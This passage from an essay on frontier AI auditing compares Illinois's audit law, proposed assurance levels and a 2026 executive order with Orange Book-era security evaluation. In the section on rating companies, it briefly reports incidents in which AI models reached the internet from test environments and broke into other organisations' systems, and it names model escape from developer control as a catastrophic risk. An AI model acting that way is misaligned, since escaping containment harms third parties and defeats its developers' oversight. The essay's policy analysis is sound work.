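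An audit's length is better compared with how long its findings stay true. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. A three-week AAL-1 audit can finish while the model is still new, but a three-month AAL-2 audit would often end after the company or a competitor had released a better one.

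The federal government faced this choice in June 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order on testing advanced models before release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the requested access period was cut from 90 days in an earlier draft to one month in the final order. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, a month is enough for AAL-1 but too short for AAL-2.

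Illinois avoids the queue because its audits don't delay releases, so developers don't have to sell last year's model while they wait for a rating. But the public may use a model for most of a year before an auditor examines how the company handled it.

Brundage and colleagues propose varying the timing of audits by subject. Auditors would examine a company's management once or twice a year, respond to each major release or serious incident, and automatically monitor the parts most likely to change. Findings would lapse when their assumptions no longer held.

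### Paperwork, buyers and auditors' pay

The Illinois audit starts from a framework that companies write for outsiders. Orange Book vendors hired contractors to write design documents that their own programmers never used, and an AI company could similarly have a team write a framework that its researchers ignore. The auditor should notice if the company's practice differs from its framework, but the company can reduce the risk of a mismatch by making only vague promises, which are easy to keep.

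AAL-2 is less exposed to this because much of its evidence comes from records that people make as they work, such as test logs and release checklists. Even these records can turn into paperwork once staff know that auditors read them. Martin has seen standards reduced to ticking boxes. He suggests that standards can take an organisation 80 or 90 percent of the way, and that its leaders should then ask what important risks the standard has missed.

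The second lesson from computer security concerned demand. The Orange Book relied on government purchasing, and officials often waived the requirement. The Illinois law creates much stronger demand by making audits mandatory for large developers, though the maximum fine for a first violation is about the price of one AAL-2 audit.

The other two American schemes still depend on someone wanting the result. Brundage and colleagues propose that governments require audits of the AI systems they buy and that insurers take the audits into account, which is close to the NCSC's original plan. Martin's experience suggests that companies may prefer compulsion. Around 2018, British telecommunications firms asked the government to make its security requests legally binding. Their boards, when presented with expensive measures, wanted to know whether the measures were compulsory and whether competitors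 were taking them too. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its promise to pause. Such a board can't get that assurance from the White House Accord, because a competitor can leave at any time.

A legal duty to be audited doesn't make a company want a strict auditor. In Illinois the developer chooses and pays the auditor, as vendors do under the Common Criteria. The law bars either party from having a financial interest in the other and bars fees that depend on the result. These rules prevent the most obvious abuses, but an auditor who hopes to be rehired still has a reason to be lenient, and a developer can ask several firms how they would approach the audit before choosing one.

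Publishing the auditors' names and methods may help, because outsiders can then compare auditors' work. California's registry may also help if the state uses it to exclude bad auditors. Brundage and colleagues go further, calling for standard contracts to prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and a body to supervise the auditors, like the one that oversees financial auditors in the United States. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

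Federal testing has a related weakness. The June order relies partly on "trusted partners", and the Federation of American Scientists objects that no established criteria exist for choosing them. It proposes that the Department of Defense assign the work to research centres the government already funds. This would remove the auditors' commercial motive but could leave them with little reason to work quickly.

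### What an auditor can check

Orange Book evaluators argued over wording, but they had an exact policy to check. A system that let a user with only a Secret clearance read a Top Secret file violated that policy, whatever the consequences.

AI safety has nothing comparable. The Illinois law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The causes it lists include expert-level help with making weapons and a model's escape from its developer's control. This is a reasonable description of what to prevent, but an auditor can't determine by inspecting a model whether it poses such a risk. Two experts could read the same model's answers about a virus and disagree about whether they amount to expert-level help. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour et al., 2023) lists the lack of universal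 definitions and the huge number of possible uses among the main obstacles to AI standards.

RAND examined seven security compliance regimes in American industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and found that they work by enforcing common standards. Illinois has required audits before any such standard exists for AI, so each company must supply its own. The Orange Book's exact rules suited shared mainframes but obstructed officers who handled military messages. Because the Illinois law has no exact rules, it can't be tied as closely to one generation of models, but auditors also have much less basis for failing a company.

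Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thinks the June order shows what happens when officials review models without a clear requirement. According to SmarterX's summary, he argues that a programme billed as voluntary has become an approval process in practice, and that nobody knows what a company must do to get its model cleared. He would replace the regulation of individual models with government-certified auditors who check each company against its own published framework. He also contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, so his support for auditing companies is not independent evidence for its argument.

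### Rating the company or the model

Incidents in 2026 strengthen the case for auditing companies. Infosecurity Magazine notes that Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and broke into other organisations' systems, and that OpenAI and Meta also disclosed testing incidents. A certificate for a finished product would be weak evidence of how securely its maker runs experiments. Illinois covers part of this by normally requiring large developers to send the state a quarterly summary of the risks from using their models internally.

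Brundage and colleagues give other reasons to audit a developer as a whole. A company has many models at once, and auditors may examine only the best-behaved one. Components that are safe separately can be dangerous in combination, as the Red Book showed with cascading networks. Safeguards on a public service are little use if a thief can copy the model from a poorly guarded server and run it without them.

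But customers use the model, and a company with careful procedures can still release a dangerous one, because its staff may follow every step but test for the wrong things. Even specialists who examine the product itself can miss a flaw for a long time. NinjaLab found one in Infineon's chips that about 80 evaluations had missed. An audit that never examines the product cannot find such a flaw. A rating of the company alone would also not help a buyer choose between two of its models.

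The NCSC's Rating Maintenance Phase combined the two approaches, and something similar might work for AI. Outside evaluators could examine one leading model closely and then check how the company tests its successors. This would cost less than fully evaluating every model, and the evaluators would know from the first evaluation what the company's tests had missed.

The scheme would also need an objective rule for how much change is too much, which the NCSC never found. The developers of an operating system at least knew which features they had added, but a new AI model can have abilities that its developers did not plan and have not thought to test. Illinois, like California, lets each developer decide in its own framework.
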